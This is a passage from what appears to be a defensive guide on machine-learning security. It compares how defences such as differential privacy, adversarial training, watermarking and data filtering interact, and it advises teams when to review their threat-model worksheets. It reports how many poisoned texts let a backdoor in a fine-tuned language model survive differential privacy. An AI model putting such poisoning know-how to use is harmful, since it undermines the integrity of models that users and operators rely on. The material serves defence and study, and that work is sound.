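Fingerprinting, which recognises a copy from the behaviour of an ordinary trained model, avoided these conflicts. But the method tested could wrongly identify an independent model as a copy if it had been trained on similar data.

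The effect that weakens a watermark can also weaken an attacker's backdoor. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this on a three-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned on 67,349 short texts to tell positive from negative ones.

| Poisoned texts | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, strong differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
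| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

The protection lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. It was very effective against 67 poisoned texts but useless against 3,367, so before relying on it, a team should estimate how many examples an attacker could add.

Differential privacy may also make poisoned updates harder to detect when many devices train a shared model and a filter checks the updates they send. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that the added noise can hide the difference between a poisoned update and an honest but unusual one.

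Adversarial training can increase the risk of other attacks. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, cite studies in which it made membership inference easier, and suggest that such side effects arise because a defence changes how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. Waheed and colleagues found that copies of adversarially trained models often agreed more closely with their originals than copies of ordinarily trained models did. But on small photographs, the model with the strongest adversarial training was only about 62% accurate, so the researchers couldn't tell whether robustness itself made copying easier.

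Szyller and Asokan tested defences in pairs, while Waheed and colleagues tested one defence at a time against one kind of attack. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (*Landseer*, May 2026) built software that tests larger combinations. Of the 35 published defences they began with, 11 had no public code, and they got only 14 to run and reproduce the published results. They tested 11 defences in more than 700 combinations, using one set of small photographs and one small network.

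The stage at which a defence acted affected how well it combined with others. Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors from the finished model, but combining it with filtering the data before training improved both defences. Watermarks also conflicted with backdoor removal, probably because a watermark of this kind is itself a backdoor. When adversarial training followed, filtering the data worked better before adding the watermark than after, as a later filter may discard the watermark's unusual examples.

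Defences applied before or during training affected other measures in more than 95% of combinations. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Sharma and colleagues counted improvements as well as losses. Any change above 2% could also qualify, even though they put normal variation between training runs at about 3%.

They also found a conflict between adversarial training and fingerprinting, whereas Szyller and Asokan had earlier found that the fingerprint still worked. The two studies used different methods of adversarial training, so a team can't look up its own combination of defences in a table. It should remeasure accuracy and resistance to each attack with all its planned defences switched on. Query caps, payment delays and account checks are good first choices partly because they don't change how the model trains.

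### How the exercise goes wrong

A team may assume that access is closed even though somebody is reselling it. A partner of the bank might share its login with subcontractors, or a customer of the language model might sell queries to strangers. The signs include an account active day and night, connections from many unrelated networks, and questions that have nothing to do with the customer's business. The team should then grade access for the people who could buy from the reseller.

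Data sources can also change without a review. An engineer might add a public dataset to fix a weakness in the model and never update the worksheet. The team may notice that the training set has grown by more records than the provenance log accounts for, or that it contains a new language or file format.

Owners often judge gain only by what they would lose. A delivery company might ignore an error that wrongly approves a $5 refund, but someone who can repeat it 1,000 times makes $5,000. If people repeatedly try to cause an error with a gain grade of 0, or offer online guides or services for causing it, that is a sign that the grade is wrong.

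The recorded answers may also stay the same after the model has changed. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes the review of Husky AI, a small service that decides whether a photograph shows a husky. The author marked poisoning through users' uploads as not applicable, because the service didn't learn from them. The author also accepted the risk that someone could read the model file, since the weights would have been published if they hadn't been too large to upload. The review also recorded that there was no query limit yet to restrict repeated guesses.

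All three entries were reasonable for that version. If Husky AI later learned from corrections, the entry on poisoning would no longer be correct. A worksheet older than the current model is a warning sign, as are test results for a previous version.

### When to review the answers

The team can link reviews to changes it already records:

| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new group of users, reseller or pricing plan | Access |
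| Answers that now include scores, explanations or reasoning | Access |
| A new data source, labelling contractor or base model | Data |
| Retraining that starts to use live inputs or feedback | Access and data |
| A new decision based on the model's output, or a new tool connected to it | Gain |
| A cheaper attack, or a successful attack on a similar system | The estimate for that attack |
| A new or removed defence | All the other defences, tested together |

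Adding a tool to an application calls for a review even if the model stays the same. OWASP points out that a conclusion about a model's security doesn't automatically apply to the application around it.

Most retraining runs need only a short check. The team confirms that the sources, label rules and users haven't changed and records the new model version on the worksheet. The release software can enforce this by refusing to deploy a model whose version number isn't on the worksheet. People can resell access and attacks can become easier even if the model stays the same, so the team should also schedule full reviews, perhaps every six months for the bank and once a year for the factory.
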